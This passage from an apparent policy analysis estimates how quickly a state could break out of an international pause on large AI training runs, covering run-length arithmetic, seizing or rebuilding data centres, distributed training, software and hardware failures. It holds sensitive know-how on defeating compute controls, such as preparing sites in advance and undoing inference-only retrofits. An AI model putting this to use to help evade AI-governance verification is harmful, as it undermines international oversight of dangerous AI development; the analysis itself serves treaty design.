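These totals cover only the final training run and leave out the experiments a developer runs beforehand, as Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* explains. OpenAI's projected spending on computing for research and development rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to about $9 billion in 2025, and most of its 2024 computing went to experiments. A state can skip much of this work only if it repeats a recipe it already knows.

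### From the total to the length of the run

The run length is the same division as in the nuclear case, with one extra term for the time chips spend waiting:

run length in seconds = total FLOP ÷ (number of chips × peak FLOP per second per chip × share of peak achieved)

An H100 is rated at roughly 10¹⁵ FLOP per second. Assuming they reach 40 per cent of that speed, 100,000 H100s together perform 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP per second and finish a run of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP in 12.5 million seconds, or about 145 days. A million chips take about 14 days if they can all work on one model. The table gives the same calculation for other totals, including 16 chips, the largest set the MIRI draft would leave unmonitored.

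| Run | Total FLOP | 16 chips | 100,000 chips | 1 million chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI draft: approval needed | 10²² | 18 days | 4 minutes | 25 seconds |
| MIRI draft: limit on retraining old models | 10²³ | 6 months | 42 minutes | 4 minutes |
| MIRI draft: ban on new models | 10²⁴ | 5 years | 7 hours | 42 minutes |
| GPT-4 | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | 104 years | 6 days | 15 hours |
| Grok 4 | 5 × 10²⁶ | 2,500 years | 145 days | 14 days |
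| Largest models of 2026 (Nesov) | 1.3 × 10²⁷ | 6,400 years | 376 days | 38 days |

Scher and colleagues say that 16 H100s would need around a week to perform 10²² FLOP, compared with 18 days in the table. They assume that the chips run at full rated speed.

The share of peak is the least certain number in the formula. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* cites leaked data suggesting that OpenAI trained GPT-4 on around 25,000 of Nvidia's older A100 chips for 90 to 100 days. If an H100 is about three times as good as an A100, as Josh You of Epoch AI told Transformer, the GPT-4 total in the table implies that the chips reached roughly 30 per cent of their peak. For Grok 4, Epoch AI estimates 246 million H100-hours, which is 102 days on 100,000 chips and implies about 56 per cent. Epoch AI worked out both FLOP totals from the hardware and had to assume something about its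 efficiency, so the percentages show how far apart reasonable assumptions can be rather than what the chips were measured to achieve. With 100,000 chips, a run of Grok 4's size takes about 190 days at 30 per cent and about 100 days at 56 per cent.

Breakout time also depends on the number format. The rated speed of 990 trillion FLOP per second applies to 16-bit numbers, and an H100 is about twice as fast with 8-bit numbers, which are less precise. A developer able to do the whole run in 8-bit arithmetic at the same share of peak would need about 72 days instead of 145. For their legal limits, Scher and colleagues count either the 16-bit equivalent or the total operations in the format the developer uses, whichever is higher. This rule stops a developer from lowering its counted FLOP by switching to a less precise format, but the chips would still run faster in that format.

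Commercial practice is a poor guide to how many chips a state would use. By You's estimate, a run of 10²⁷ FLOP would take at least 200,000 chips, for which the formula gives the same 145 days. He also estimates that a training run 100 times the size of GPT-4's would need 800,000 chips for months. He said it would be "pretty irresponsible" for OpenAI to use around half its chips on a single run for three months, because the company needs them to serve customers and run experiments. A government that had seized a consolidated site would have no such customers, or would already have accepted losing them. If it controlled a site like Anthropic and Amazon's data centre at New Carlisle, which Epoch AI puts at about 700,000 H100-equivalents, it could repeat the Grok 4 run in about three weeks once all the chips worked as one cluster.

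### Better algorithms shorten the run

Even if a pause froze the number of chips, better algorithms would probably keep shortening the run. The threefold yearly fall in FLOP that Scher and colleagues cite comes from a 2024 paper by Anson Ho and others, so it describes the period before reasoning models. More recent work has not settled the rate. In February 2026, Ho, of Epoch AI, called algorithmic progress "the least understood driver of AI progress" in a newsletter headline.

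At the historical rate, a state that wants a model as capable as Grok 4 needs 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP at the start of a pause, 1.7 × 10²⁶ a year later and 1.9 × 10²⁵ after three years. On 100,000 chips, the run would take 145 days at the start, 48 days after one year and about five days after three. On a million chips, it would take 14 days, then five days, then 13 hours. The table also includes two assumed rates, a slower one in case limits on research are effective and a faster one in case they fail and AI systems speed up the research.

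| Yearly fall in FLOP needed | Start of the pause | After one year | After three years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times (assumed) | 145 days | 96 days | 43 days |
| 3 times (historical) | 145 days | 48 days | 5 days |
| 6 times (assumed) | 145 days | 24 days | 16 hours |

Progress can also come in jumps that a smooth yearly rate doesn't show. According to the 2024 estimate, the transformer, the network design behind nearly all of today's language models, cut the operations needed by a factor of 7.2 on its own, equal to nearly two years of ordinary progress. A discovery of that size during a pause would shorten the 145-day run to 20 days. Scher and colleagues worry more about such jumps than about steady improvement, because steady improvement would give governments plenty of signs that the agreement was becoming unstable, while a jump might give them hardly any.

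One foreseeable gain comes from sparsity, a design in which the model uses only a fraction of its weights for each piece of text. According to Nesov, a model that uses one weight in eight gets about three times as much out of its training FLOP as a model that uses all of them, and one that uses one in thirty gets about six times as much. But sparser models need more training data. Nesov expects the largest models of 2028 to have less than a quarter of the data they would ideally use, and he is unsure how much of the gain would remain. A state racing to finish a run would face the same shortage, so the historical rate may overstate its progress at the largest scales.

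Better algorithms would also undermine the limit on small clusters. Sixteen chips would need five years to train a model with 10²⁴ FLOP today. After three years of algorithmic progress at the historical rate, they could train an equally capable model in about 67 days. To keep the limit as strict as it was on the first day, governments would have to lower it from 16 H100s to about five after one year and to less than one after three. Scher and colleagues recognize that the limit would eventually reach ordinary consumer computers, and they would rather restrict research than have governments monitor those. The draft would also let the head of its technical body lower the FLOP limits immediately, subject to the Executive Council's approval after thirty days. A lower legal limit helps against small hidden clusters, but it doesn't lengthen the breakout time of a state that has taken over a large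 site and is ignoring the limits.

### What a FLOP total leaves out

Dividing FLOP by speed works best for pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns from a large body of text. Developers now follow it with a good deal of reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts problems whose answers a program can check, and training strengthens whatever produced the right answers. The Decoder's *Compute scaling drives reasoning model gains but cannot last forever* put this stage at between 10²³ and 10²⁴ FLOP in 2025, when Grok 3's whole training run had taken more than 10²⁶. But the compute used for reinforcement learning was growing about tenfold every three to five months, and at that pace it would have reached 10²⁶ FLOP within a year.

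Reinforcement learning makes total FLOP a less reliable measure of a completed breakout. According to Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies*, recent reasoning training often improves a model more per unit of computing than other training done after pretraining. A state that already holds a frontier model's weights could therefore make real gains with a training run far smaller than the original. The 10²³ FLOP limit on retraining old models is meant to prevent this, but 100,000 chips would pass it in 42 minutes.

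However, the 42-minute estimate is too low for reinforcement learning, because the model has to generate its attempts one token at a time and the chips spend much of that time fetching data from memory instead of calculating. If the share of peak performance fell to 8 per cent, a fifth of the earlier assumption, reaching 10²³ FLOP would take three and a half hours and reaching 10²⁴ would take a day and a half. These times are still very short, so the error matters little for a large site. It matters more for estimates of a full frontier run, where a large reinforcement-learning stage could add weeks that the simple formula misses.

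Ranking models by training FLOP alone can put a weaker model ahead of a stronger one. OpenAI used less computing for GPT-5's final training run than for that of GPT-4.5, which preceded it by about six months, yet GPT-5 was the stronger model. Epoch AI thinks OpenAI focused on training a smaller model further because scaling up would have taken more time in a competitive market. Epoch AI expected OpenAI to return to larger runs once it had learned to use more computing after pre-training.

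The total also depends on which computing is counted. In distillation, developers train a model to imitate the answers of a stronger one, which passes on some of the stronger model's ability for much less computing. The state's own total then looks small because most of the computing went into the stronger model earlier. Scher and colleagues count any process that adjusts a model's weights, which covers distillation but does not appear to cover the computing that the stronger model uses to write the answers. Epoch AI notes that distillation and the training of reward models, which score a model's answers during reinforcement learning, use a lot of computing and affect ability but fall outside the usual categories.

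A finished model's abilities also depend on how people run it. It does better with tools such as web search and code execution, and a reasoning model often does better with more time to think. Both use computing that training totals leave out. A state with a large consolidated site has plenty of computing and, under the MIRI draft, could use it to run existing models without breaking any rule. After a breakout, it could use the same chips to run the new model much more intensively than a company would for paying customers. Two states that finish identical runs could therefore end up with quite different abilities.

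Scher and colleagues concede part of this. They see the new emphasis on computing at the time of use as one early sign that large training runs may matter less, and they expect their agreement to be sufficient only if governments adopt it soon. They write that if simply running a model could cause a catastrophe, governments would have to control the use of models as well as their training, which would be more invasive.

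## Estimate how long the chips take to become a working cluster

A training run of Grok 4's size would take 100,000 H100s 145 days, and it can begin only once the chips work as one machine. A government that takes over a running data centre might reach that point within days. If its chips are in a warehouse and it has no building, power or cooling for them, it might need a year. The time also depends on who breaks out, because governments, data-centre operators and companies that rent computing have access to different chips.

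### Who could take which chips

A government can seize any chips on its own territory, so their location matters more to it than who owns them. In May 2025 the United States had about three-quarters of the computing power in the world's AI clusters and China had 15 per cent, by Epoch AI's count. Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy (2026) put the European Union's share below 5 per cent in *The Compute Coalition*, a Carnegie Endowment paper. They think all of Europe's large, publicly reported AI data centres together have less computing power than Amazon and Anthropic's site at New Carlisle, Indiana.

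China's share is smaller when chips are counted by owner. Chinese companies owned just over 5 per cent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026), while Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned more than 70 per cent. Google had the equivalent of about five million H100s, or a quarter of the total, which implies a world stock of about 20 million. China would then have about one million H100-equivalents by ownership, or about three million if its share of clusters in May 2025 held for the whole stock. The lower figure is the better starting point because Epoch AI found that China's share had been shrinking.

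Epoch AI's ownership count leaves out smuggled chips, which Beijing could presumably use. Epoch AI cites an estimate that smugglers shipped more than 100,000 Nvidia chips to China in 2024. The AI 2040 scenario also allows for chips that China might hide before an agreement. A reader's comment under *Plan A*, a post by the AI Futures Project, which wrote the scenario, quotes the project's estimate that a capable Chinese effort starting a year in advance could divert 0.1 to 1.4 per cent of the world's AI computing power. With today's stock, that would be 20,000 to 280,000 chips.

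No country has all its chips in one place. Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia has about 7 per cent of the computing capacity of Colossus 2, the world's largest AI data centre, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. If Colossus 2 has reached the 1.4 million H100-equivalents that Epoch AI forecast for 2026, Horinger has about 100,000, as many as the site in the opening case. The 86 sites that Epoch AI tracks worldwide hold about 44 per cent of all AI computing power, or more than 100,000 H100-equivalents each on average. To consolidate the rest, governments would have to move the chips or include many more sites.

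A company can use rented chips only as long as their owners allow it, and OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all their hardware, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). Anthropic rents part of Colossus and Colossus 2 for $1.25 billion a month, under contracts that either side can end on 90 days' notice, according to SpaceX's share-offering document, as quoted by the programmer Simon Willison (2026). In a breakout, the operator probably wouldn't wait 90 days before cutting off access.

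The table applies these shares to a world stock of 20 million. The company figures are for the end of 2025.

| Who breaks out | Chips within reach | H100-equivalents | Who could take them back |
|---|---|---|---|
| US government | All chips in the country | About 15 million | Other states |
| Chinese government | All chips in the country | 1 to 3 million | Other states |
| Google | Its own chips | About 5 million | The governments that host them |
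| OpenAI | Almost entirely rented chips | About 1.7 million | The owners, or the governments that host them |
| SpaceXAI | The chips it uses, many at its own sites | About 0.6 million | The governments that host them |

SpaceXAI (Elon Musk's AI company, formerly xAI) would be the hardest of these companies to switch off from outside. Its Colossus 2 site in Memphis takes no power from the grid and runs on gas turbines at a former power station across the state line in Mississippi, according to Cleanview's *Colossus 1 & 2*. But police could shut down the turbines, so even SpaceXAI would have to hide a run or find a government willing to protect it.

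### The fastest build on record

xAI built the first Colossus cluster in a former Electrolux factory in Memphis in 2024. Musk wrote that the 100,000-chip cluster had taken 122 days "from start to finish", as Fortune (2024) reported. NVIDIA (2024), which supplied the chips and the network, gave the same figure for the building and the computer together. xAI then doubled the cluster to 200,000 chips in 92 days, according to xAI's *Our gigafactory of compute*.

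Those two periods add up to 214 days, but xAI's timeline shows 276 days from breaking ground in May 2024 to full scale in February 2025. The company probably started the 92-day count when work on the second half began, about two months after it finished the first. Counted from the end of the first half, the second 100,000 chips took 154 days. The better estimate for all 200,000 chips is therefore 276 days.

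xAI is also known for a third figure, 19 days. Tom's Hardware credited the company with setting up the whole supercomputer in that time, compared with the usual four years. NVIDIA says only that 19 days passed between the arrival of the first rack, a cabinet of servers, and the start of training, so training began before all 100,000 chips were online. Tom's Hardware dates the opening to July, while Musk announced the full cluster in September.

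Power was the hardest part, because the site had 8 megawatts (MW) from the grid when it opened and 100,000 H100s need about 155 MW. The local utility raised the supply to 50 MW over the summer, and xAI made up the difference with mobile generators, the first of which had arrived in June. The first substation able to deliver 150 MW wasn't ready until spring 2025, according to Tom's Hardware, more than half a year after the chips came online.

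These are mostly company claims, and data-centre companies have reasons to exaggerate. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* compared satellite pictures with announcements by Khazna, a builder of data centres in the United Arab Emirates. Khazna said in April 2025 that the steel structures of its 100 MW site at Ajman were complete, but images from that month showed unfinished foundations. Khazna had also promised to open the site by the third quarter of 2025 and later moved the first phase to December 2026.

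Colossus 2 is better evidence that xAI built quickly, because outsiders could watch its construction. Eliahou Ontiveros, Patel and Zhou (2025), in *xAI's Colossus 2*, counted 119 chillers at the site on 22 August 2025, five and a half months after xAI bought the warehouse. They estimated that these could cool about 110,000 of Nvidia's newer GB200 chips, and that Oracle, Crusoe and OpenAI had needed 15 months to build as much cooling capacity. Even with the cooling in place, xAI still had to pay for the chips, and Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues expected large-scale training there only in early 2026.

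### An intact data centre running permitted work

Breakout is quickest at a site that is already running, because its building, power and cooling work. The government has to take control of the site, stop the permitted work, install its training software and test the machine. Gaining control could take a day if the operator's staff cooperate. If the operator is a foreign company, it could cancel passwords or erase software remotely, and the government's engineers would have to reinstall the software. The estimate assumes that gaining control takes one to three days.

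Testing should take less time than it took xAI, because the chips have already run for months and technicians have replaced many of the faulty ones. xAI's 19 days included installing and connecting the first racks, so 19 days is a reasonable upper limit. The lower limit, one more day, is also an assumption and applies only to a site that has trained models recently. These limits give a range of two days to about three weeks.

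Whether a site belongs in this category depends on its network. xAI says each server in Colossus can exchange 2.8 terabits of data per second with the others, and lists that bandwidth as intended for training. A site that has only served customers may have much less bandwidth. Under the MIRI draft, inspectors could still approve small training runs, and any site that hosted them would have a reason to keep a training network. Negotiators could therefore lengthen the breakout time considerably by confining these runs to a few small sites.

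### A data centre that can only run finished models

The MIRI draft's limit on the links between servers would slow training by slowing the exchange of results at every step. Suppose, with invented figures, that each server computes for 10 seconds and then exchanges 500 gigabytes with the others. At Colossus's 2.8 terabits per second, the exchange takes 1.4 seconds. At 25 gigabits per second, the speed above which Scher and colleagues count machines as one set, it takes 160 seconds. Each step would then take about 15 times as long, so the 145-day run would take nearly six years.

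A state would remove such a limit before training if it could. A limit that exists only in software might last a few hours once the government's engineers controlled the site. If inspectors had taken out the switches and network cards, the engineers would need replacements and time to install and test them. *Plan A* calls for further work on "inference-only retrofit capacity", the ability to convert data centres so that they can run models but not train them. Engineers do not yet have a proven design for such a conversion or a record of how long it takes to undo.

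The closest figures come from new data centres. Epoch AI assumes 150 days between a finished roof and first operation, for fitting out the interior, installing racks and connecting the network. A refit skips the first two jobs, so 150 days should be a cautious upper limit. The 19 days at Colossus are again the best lower limit, since xAI's technicians installed racks as well as network cables in that time. But training had only started by then, and refitting all 100,000 chips would probably take longer. xAI's 92 days for its second 100,000 chips are a reasonable middle estimate, though they too include installing the racks.

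This range of three weeks to five months assumes that the replacement equipment is already in the country. Colossus uses three layers of switches, with ports of up to 800 gigabits per second, and a specialised network card for each connection. A government could buy the equipment before the breakout, which inspectors might notice, or strip it from other data centres. Otherwise, the government would have to order it while others were imposing sanctions. Without a supplier's delivery date, an analyst has to assume a delay. A three-month delay would raise the range to about four to eight months.

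Improvised equipment might be good enough. NVIDIA says its network keeps 95 per cent of its rated data throughput at Colossus's scale, while standard Ethernet keeps 60 per cent. NVIDIA sells the better network, so it has a reason to exaggerate the gap. Even on its figures, the exchange in the invented example would take 2.3 seconds instead of 1.4, and the whole run would take about 7 per cent longer. A state in a hurry would accept losing ten days of training to avoid waiting months for the best switches.

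### Chips in storage and no site ready

Without a site, the government has to find a building, supply it with power and cooling, move in the racks, connect them and test the cluster. Several of these jobs can overlap, so the total time is shorter than the sum of their durations. The table gives a fast and a slow real example of each job at sites of roughly 100 to 200 MW.

| Step | Fast example | Slow example |
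|---|---|---|
| Building | xAI reused a factory | Ajman's roof was still unfinished 13 months after ground-breaking |
| Power | About 3 months, from xAI's first mobile generators to first operation | 5 years or more for a grid connection in Virginia |
| Cooling | Less than 4 months at Colossus | 5.5 months for about 200 MW at Colossus 2 |
| Racks, network and testing | 19 days until training began at Colossus | 150 days, Epoch AI's standard assumption |

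The complete projects take from four months to several years. Colossus took four months, and OpenAI's Stargate site at Abilene, Texas, took 13 months to power its first 147 MW. Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that a typical large project takes 22 months from approval to running chips in the United Arab Emirates, 24 in the United States, 34 in Britain and 42 in Germany. Their figures exclude the time developers spend beforehand buying land and getting it permitted. The Federation of American Scientists puts the usual time from concept to completion at 18 to 30 months.

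A determined government with 100,000 H100s would need about four to 13 months to build a working cluster. This range excludes the German figure, which mostly reflects queues for a congested grid, because a government that had just broken a treaty would not wait in them. Finishing in four months would require an empty building with a strong floor, generators that are available immediately and a team as good as xAI's. Thirteen months is a fair estimate for a government that has plenty of money but has to start from bare ground.

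Larger stocks take longer, mainly because they need more power. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) reports that large American sites took between 1 and 3.6 years from the start of construction to reach 1 gigawatt (GW). A million H100s need about 1.5 GW. When xAI announced plans for a million chips in Memphis, the head of the local utility warned that the expansion might not be possible, according to Fortune (2025).

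Chips with the same rating in H100-equivalents can differ greatly in power use. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI plans a site in Michigan with 1.4 GW for 2.9 million H100-equivalents. That is about a third of the power that actual H100s need for the same rated speed. A state that stored the newest chips could run 100,000 H100-equivalents on about 50 MW. China would need more power. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* notes that China has about 11 per cent of the world's AI computing measured in power, but only 5 per cent measured in H100-equivalents, so its chips use more than twice as much power for the same rated speed as the average elsewhere.

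These projects also help settle how fast technicians can bring stored machines back into use, which divided critics and defenders of the Iran deal. xAI added its second 100,000 chips at about 1,100 a day if the work took 92 days, or 650 a day if it took 154. OpenAI's Abilene site received its first chips in June 2025 and was running an estimated 100,000 by December, or about 550 a day. At those rates, a single team would need between two and a half and five years to install a million chips, so a government would have to run several teams at several buildings to finish sooner. Even at the slowest rate, 100,000 chips would take only six months. Critics who want to count every stored chip would have a much better case than Kuperman had with the centrifuges.

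### What money and state power can shorten

Money alone would probably not speed up a breakout state much, because companies already spend heavily to save time, and the delays that remain are mostly ones that money can't shorten. Phillips-Robins and colleagues calculate that a year's delay costs the owner of a 100 MW American data centre about $550 million, more than it would lose if its electricity price doubled. Their main finding is that the time needed to get power matters more than anything else.

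The state would also have already paid for the most expensive part of the cluster. Epoch AI estimates that a data centre costs about $44 billion per gigawatt of server power, including $30 billion for computing hardware. At that rate, the building, cooling and electrical equipment for 100,000 H100s would cost under $2 billion, which any state able to own so many chips could afford.

Government authority helps most with queues and permits. Data-centre developers in Virginia and much of Britain wait more than five years for a grid connection, but a government can move its site to the front of the queue and cut off other customers to free the electricity. A new transmission line takes about a decade, according to *These Data Centers Are Getting Really, Really Big*, a newsletter article. Even a government cannot build one in a few months, so it would look for a site that already has one. xAI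 chose a disused factory and later a retired power station, apparently for similar reasons.

Gas turbines can replace the grid, but manufacturers have orders that stretch into the early 2030s, the same article reports. xAI avoided that queue by renting from Solaris, an energy company that owned about 600 MW of turbines in 2025. xAI was using about 400 MW of them. Between March and May 2026, xAI installed another 19 turbines totaling about 500 MW. Some of the turbines it uses produce 35 MW each, and five of those would be enough for 100,000 H100s. A government could requisition such a fleet overnight if enough turbines were inside its borders.

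xAI also had legal advantages that most companies lack. Mississippi let it run mobile turbines for up to a year without a permit. At Memphis, 35 turbines stood on a site permitted for 15, and residents' complaints made it remove some. The NAACP, an American civil rights organisation, and environmental groups sued over the Mississippi turbines in April 2026. When the NAACP asked the court in May to shut them down, xAI replied that its data centres "cannot currently function" without them. A government in the middle of a breakout could ignore such a lawsuit. But xAI had already avoided most of the queues and permits without any emergency powers, so a government might not be much faster than 122 days. It would gain more by bringing an ordinary project, which takes two years, closer to that speed.

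The rest of the work depends on equipment from factories. A substation needs transformers, large machines that change the voltage of the supply, and even xAI had to wait for its substation at Colossus. The utility's map of July 2024 marked the 150 MW substation as a future project, and it was delivering power by May 2025. Without generators, xAI would have had to wait about ten months to start operating, even though it was in a great hurry. Chillers and network switches also come from factories, and foreign suppliers might refuse to deliver them after a breakout. More staff can speed up installation, but testing is harder to speed up because some faults appear only when all the chips run together.

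The best way to shorten the breakout is to do the slow construction before it starts. A government could spend years building power stations and ordinary data centres, for reasons nobody would question, and leave room in the data centres for its stored chips. An agreement that controls only chips would not prevent this. With the site ready, the government would need weeks instead of a year once it took the chips out of storage. Governments that want to rely on the longer estimate would also have to limit empty data centres and spare generators, at least near chip storage sites.

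### Training one model across several sites

A government may not need one large site, because engineers can train a single model across several sites. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) distinguishes distributed training, in which one organisation coordinates chips at distant sites, from decentralised training, in which many parties contribute chips without a central coordinator. A state that has seized several data centres would use distributed training.

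In data parallelism, the simplest method, each site keeps a complete copy of the model and trains it on a different part of the data. After every step, the sites exchange their proposed changes to the weights, average them and continue from the same point. The links between sites therefore carry much less data than the links within each site, but they still carry an update for the whole model at every step. For a model the size of DeepSeek-V3, with 671 billion weights, each update would be about 670 gigabytes if each weight took one byte. A home connection that uploads 60 megabits per second would need about a day to send it. Epoch AI calculates that training DeepSeek-V3 this way over such connections would take 5,000 years.

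Large companies have much faster links. Microsoft says the network between its AI data centres carries up to 400 terabits per second, according to notes by the supercomputing specialist Glenn Lockwood. That network could send the same update in about a hundredth of a second. Distance hardly matters for this method, because light takes about five milliseconds to travel 1,000 kilometres through fibre, while a training step takes seconds.

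Google trained Gemini 1 Ultra, its leading model of 2023, across several data centres, according to SemiAnalysis. NVIDIA later trained a model with 340 billion weights across two sites about 1,000 kilometres apart and kept more than 96 per cent of the speed of a single site, as AIGazine reported. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* concludes that a 10 GW run across 23 sites, on a fibre network 4,800 kilometres long, is technically feasible, though nobody has tried anything of that size. According to AIGazine's account of the study, the run would need multi-petabit links, several times what Microsoft's network carries.

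Results over ordinary internet connections are much less impressive. Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet* reported in March 2025 that a model with 10 billion weights had been trained using DiLoCo, a method in which sites exchange updates only occasionally. The method is somewhat less efficient because each site's copy of the model drifts from the others between exchanges. Frontier models are many times larger, so methods like DiLoCo matter more for small hidden clusters than for a state that controls its own fibre network.

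Even a poor connection between sites can be worth using, because two equal sites would finish a run sooner than one at any efficiency above 50 per cent. At 96 per cent efficiency, two sites with 100,000 H100s each would finish the Grok 4 run in about 76 days, compared with 145 days at one site. Ten sites the size of Horinger could finish it in about 15 days if the efficiency held, though NVIDIA's test with two sites is weak evidence for ten. An analyst should therefore count all the seized sites that have fast links between them, not just the largest.

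Distributed training still needs good sites. Each site has to hold a full copy of the model on well-connected chips, so it needs the same internal network, power and cooling as any training cluster. If inspectors have removed the switches at ten sites, engineers have to refit all ten, and spreading the run doesn't shorten the work at each. Spreading the run helps more when the chips are in storage, because ten buildings with 15 MW each are easier to supply than one with 155 MW. The Epoch AI study relied on this advantage, placing its sites near existing gas power stations with spare capacity.

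Better methods of this kind could also weaken a limit on the links inside a data centre. If the servers in the invented example needed to exchange updates only every tenth step, the run at 25 gigabits per second would take about 330 days instead of nearly six years. That is probably too optimistic, because chips that share one copy of the model have to exchange data within every step. But a limit that looks strict when governments sign an agreement may slow training less as the methods improve, and inspectors would then have to lower it or remove more of the equipment.

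## Assess the software, weights and staff

Once 100,000 chips work as one machine, the breakaway state still needs training software, data and settings that work for a frontier-size model. It also needs tools that restart the run when a chip fails, and people who have managed such a run before. Most of this is information, which a state can copy and hide much more easily than chips. But some faults appear only at full scale, and a full-scale rehearsal is much harder to hide.

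### Code written for particular chips

Programmers write small routines, called kernels, that carry out a model's arithmetic on one type of chip, and they decide how to divide the model among thousands of chips. Moving to another manufacturer's chips means redoing much of this work. DeepSeek struggled with such a move in 2025, when Chinese regulators encouraged it to switch from Nvidia to Huawei's Ascend processors. It could not complete a successful training run of its R2 model even with Huawei engineers on site, according to The Decoder's *Deepseek reportedly delayed its latest AI model after technical issues*, which relays the Financial Times. The engineers had more success getting the chips to run finished models, according to SiliconANGLE (2025). DeepSeek's V4 model also came out late, in April 2026, after the company spent months reworking its software for Huawei's chips, according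 to Vedomosti's *Bloomberg* (2026), a Russian summary of the news agency's report.

Experts have used Ascend chips for large training runs. *Pangu Ultra MoE* (2025), by Huawei's own team, describes training a very large model on about 6,000 of them, with results the team considered comparable to DeepSeek's R1. The chips reached 30 per cent of their rated speed. At that share, the Grok 4 run on 100,000 H100-equivalents would take about 190 days instead of 145, so weaker software lengthens the run as well as delaying its start.

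The gap has narrowed in 2026. In June the Shenzhen government said that a cluster of 1,000 Ascend chips had further trained DeepSeek's 1.6-trillion-weight model (James 2026, *Huawei-led team claims it post-trained DeepSeek's 1.6-trillion-parameter model*). Chinese chipmakers were still struggling with training at the time (Feng 2026, *Huawei chips refine DeepSeek model in leap for China’s AI self-reliance*). On 30 September DeepSeek released Huawei versions of several of its software libraries, and Shan and Patel (2026, *The Huawei-DeepSeek Symbiosis*) expect it to rely mainly on Huawei's software by 2028 or even 2027. DeepSeek now reportedly plans to train its V5 model on Ascend chips (TechNode 2026, *DeepSeek reportedly plans to train V5 model on Huawei Ascend chips*). If that run succeeds, analysts will have to shorten their estimates for China.

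Even a new generation of Nvidia chips can cause software problems. *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) reports that the developers of Solar Open, a model with 102 billion weights, found that some of their usual software did not yet support Nvidia's B200. Training speed fell by more than a fifth when they went from 16 machines to 60, and a data-loading fault once made the run take over eight hours to start. A consolidated stock would contain many types of chip from many owners, and a state would at first have working training code for only some of those types. A total in H100-equivalents therefore overstates what the state could use in the first weeks.

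A state could write most of the code in secret. The MIRI draft leaves sets of up to 16 H100s unmonitored, which is enough to test kernels but too few to test how thousands of chips work together. The code would also remain usable if the chips stayed the same. *An Engineering Journey Training Large Language Models at Scale on Alps* (Coles, Schuppli and colleagues, 2026) describes how engineers at the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre ran their training inside containers, which are packages that hold a program and most of the software it depends on. A state could store such a container with its chips and probably run it again years later.

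### Data and a tested recipe

*No Second Run* (2026), from the research groups SII and Xinxu AI, is the clearest public account of what a new team has to prepare. A newly formed team trained a model with 30 billion weights in three months. It first built six data pipelines with more than 30 processing stages, which turned web pages, documents and code into 1,053 collections. Poorly cleaned data damaged early versions of the model. Given only the word "deepseek", one version produced what looked like a secret access key, then repeated a block of configuration text until it reached its length limit.

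Processed training data is easy to hide. Coles and colleagues report that the data for Apertus, the Swiss model, took up about 63 terabytes, which would fit on a handful of hard drives. Collecting new data in a hurry is harder to hide. When users at the Swiss centre sent requests to large numbers of websites, outside internet providers received alerts because the traffic resembled an attack. Stored data would lose some value during a pause because it would not cover recent events, but most of what a model could learn from it about language, mathematics and code would remain useful.

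The recipe consists of the settings for the run, such as how much each step changes the weights and in what proportions to mix the data. *No Second Run* records 106 such settings and more than 130 versions of the training code. The team stopped a first pilot after one trillion tokens (the word fragments that models read) and a second after three trillion, then trained the final model on 11.8 trillion. After one trillion tokens, the first pilot averaged 47.8 across 22 tests, the second 52.0 and the final run 56.8. The team changed data and settings together, so it cannot say which change helped most.

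Those pilots used a third as many tokens as the main run. If a newcomer used the same proportion of tokens on pilots for a run of Grok 4's size, the pilots would add about 49 days on 100,000 H100s. A well-advised team would try to save time with smaller pilots. But this would be risky because small differences in small tests can grow large in a full run, as *No Second Run* points out.

Much of a usable training recipe is public. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta's report on a model with 405 billion weights, gives the settings and describes the training as very stable. No agreement could make this information secret again. The recipes for the best models of 2026 are mostly company secrets, so a government could get them only from a company within its reach or by espionage. A written recipe lasts indefinitely but becomes outdated if methods improve elsewhere.

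Some mistakes do not stop the run. Engineers watch the loss, a measure of how wrong the model's predictions are, which normally falls as the model learns. *Plumbline* (2026) catalogues 61 problems in training code, and in some of them the loss falls as usual while the model learns the wrong thing. The code for one model, GLM-5.3-Flash, ignored the marker that ends a reply, so the model did not learn when to stop writing. Other faults appeared when engineers resumed an interrupted run. The loss then differed by up to 3.7 per cent from that of an uninterrupted run, whereas repeated normal runs differed by at most 0.02 per cent, and the software gave no error message. An inexperienced team could lose weeks before noticing such faults.

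### Failures during the run

Hardware fails constantly in every large training run. While training Llama 3 on 16,384 H100s, Meta counted 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, or about one every three hours. It attributed about 78 per cent of them to confirmed or suspected hardware faults. Software restarted the run from saved copies, and engineers had to intervene significantly only three times, so the chips still spent more than 90 per cent of the time on useful training. *The Ghost in the Datacenter* (2026) reports that ByteDance reached 97 per cent over three months on 9,600 chips, despite more than 38,000 detected failures.

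These results may not carry over to 100,000 chips. In *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs*, Salpekar, Varma and colleagues (2026) estimate that a cluster of that size fails every 18 minutes and takes up to 10 minutes to restart, which leaves only 44 per cent of the time for training. Meta's method, described in the paper, divides the cluster into groups of several thousand chips, and each group trains its own copy of the model. A chip failure then stops only one group, and the share of time spent training rises to 80 per cent. If the 40 per cent of peak speed given earlier applies only to the hours when the chips are training, the 145-day run would take about 330 days with ordinary restarts and 181 with Meta's method.

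The 44 per cent figure is probably too pessimistic for an established cluster. The same Meta paper reports 2.3 interruptions per 1,000 servers per day in a job on about 32,000 chips. At eight chips per server, that rate would interrupt a 100,000-chip job about once every 50 minutes, and ordinary restarts would leave about 80 per cent of the time for training. The higher failure rate may be more accurate for chips just installed or taken out of storage. The *Salamandra Technical Report* (2025), on models trained on a brand-new cluster, notes that new clusters are more likely to contain faulty chips and to need extra tests and maintenance. The models' developers also had to resubmit the job by hand after each interruption, which would be unworkable on a cluster that fails several times an hour.

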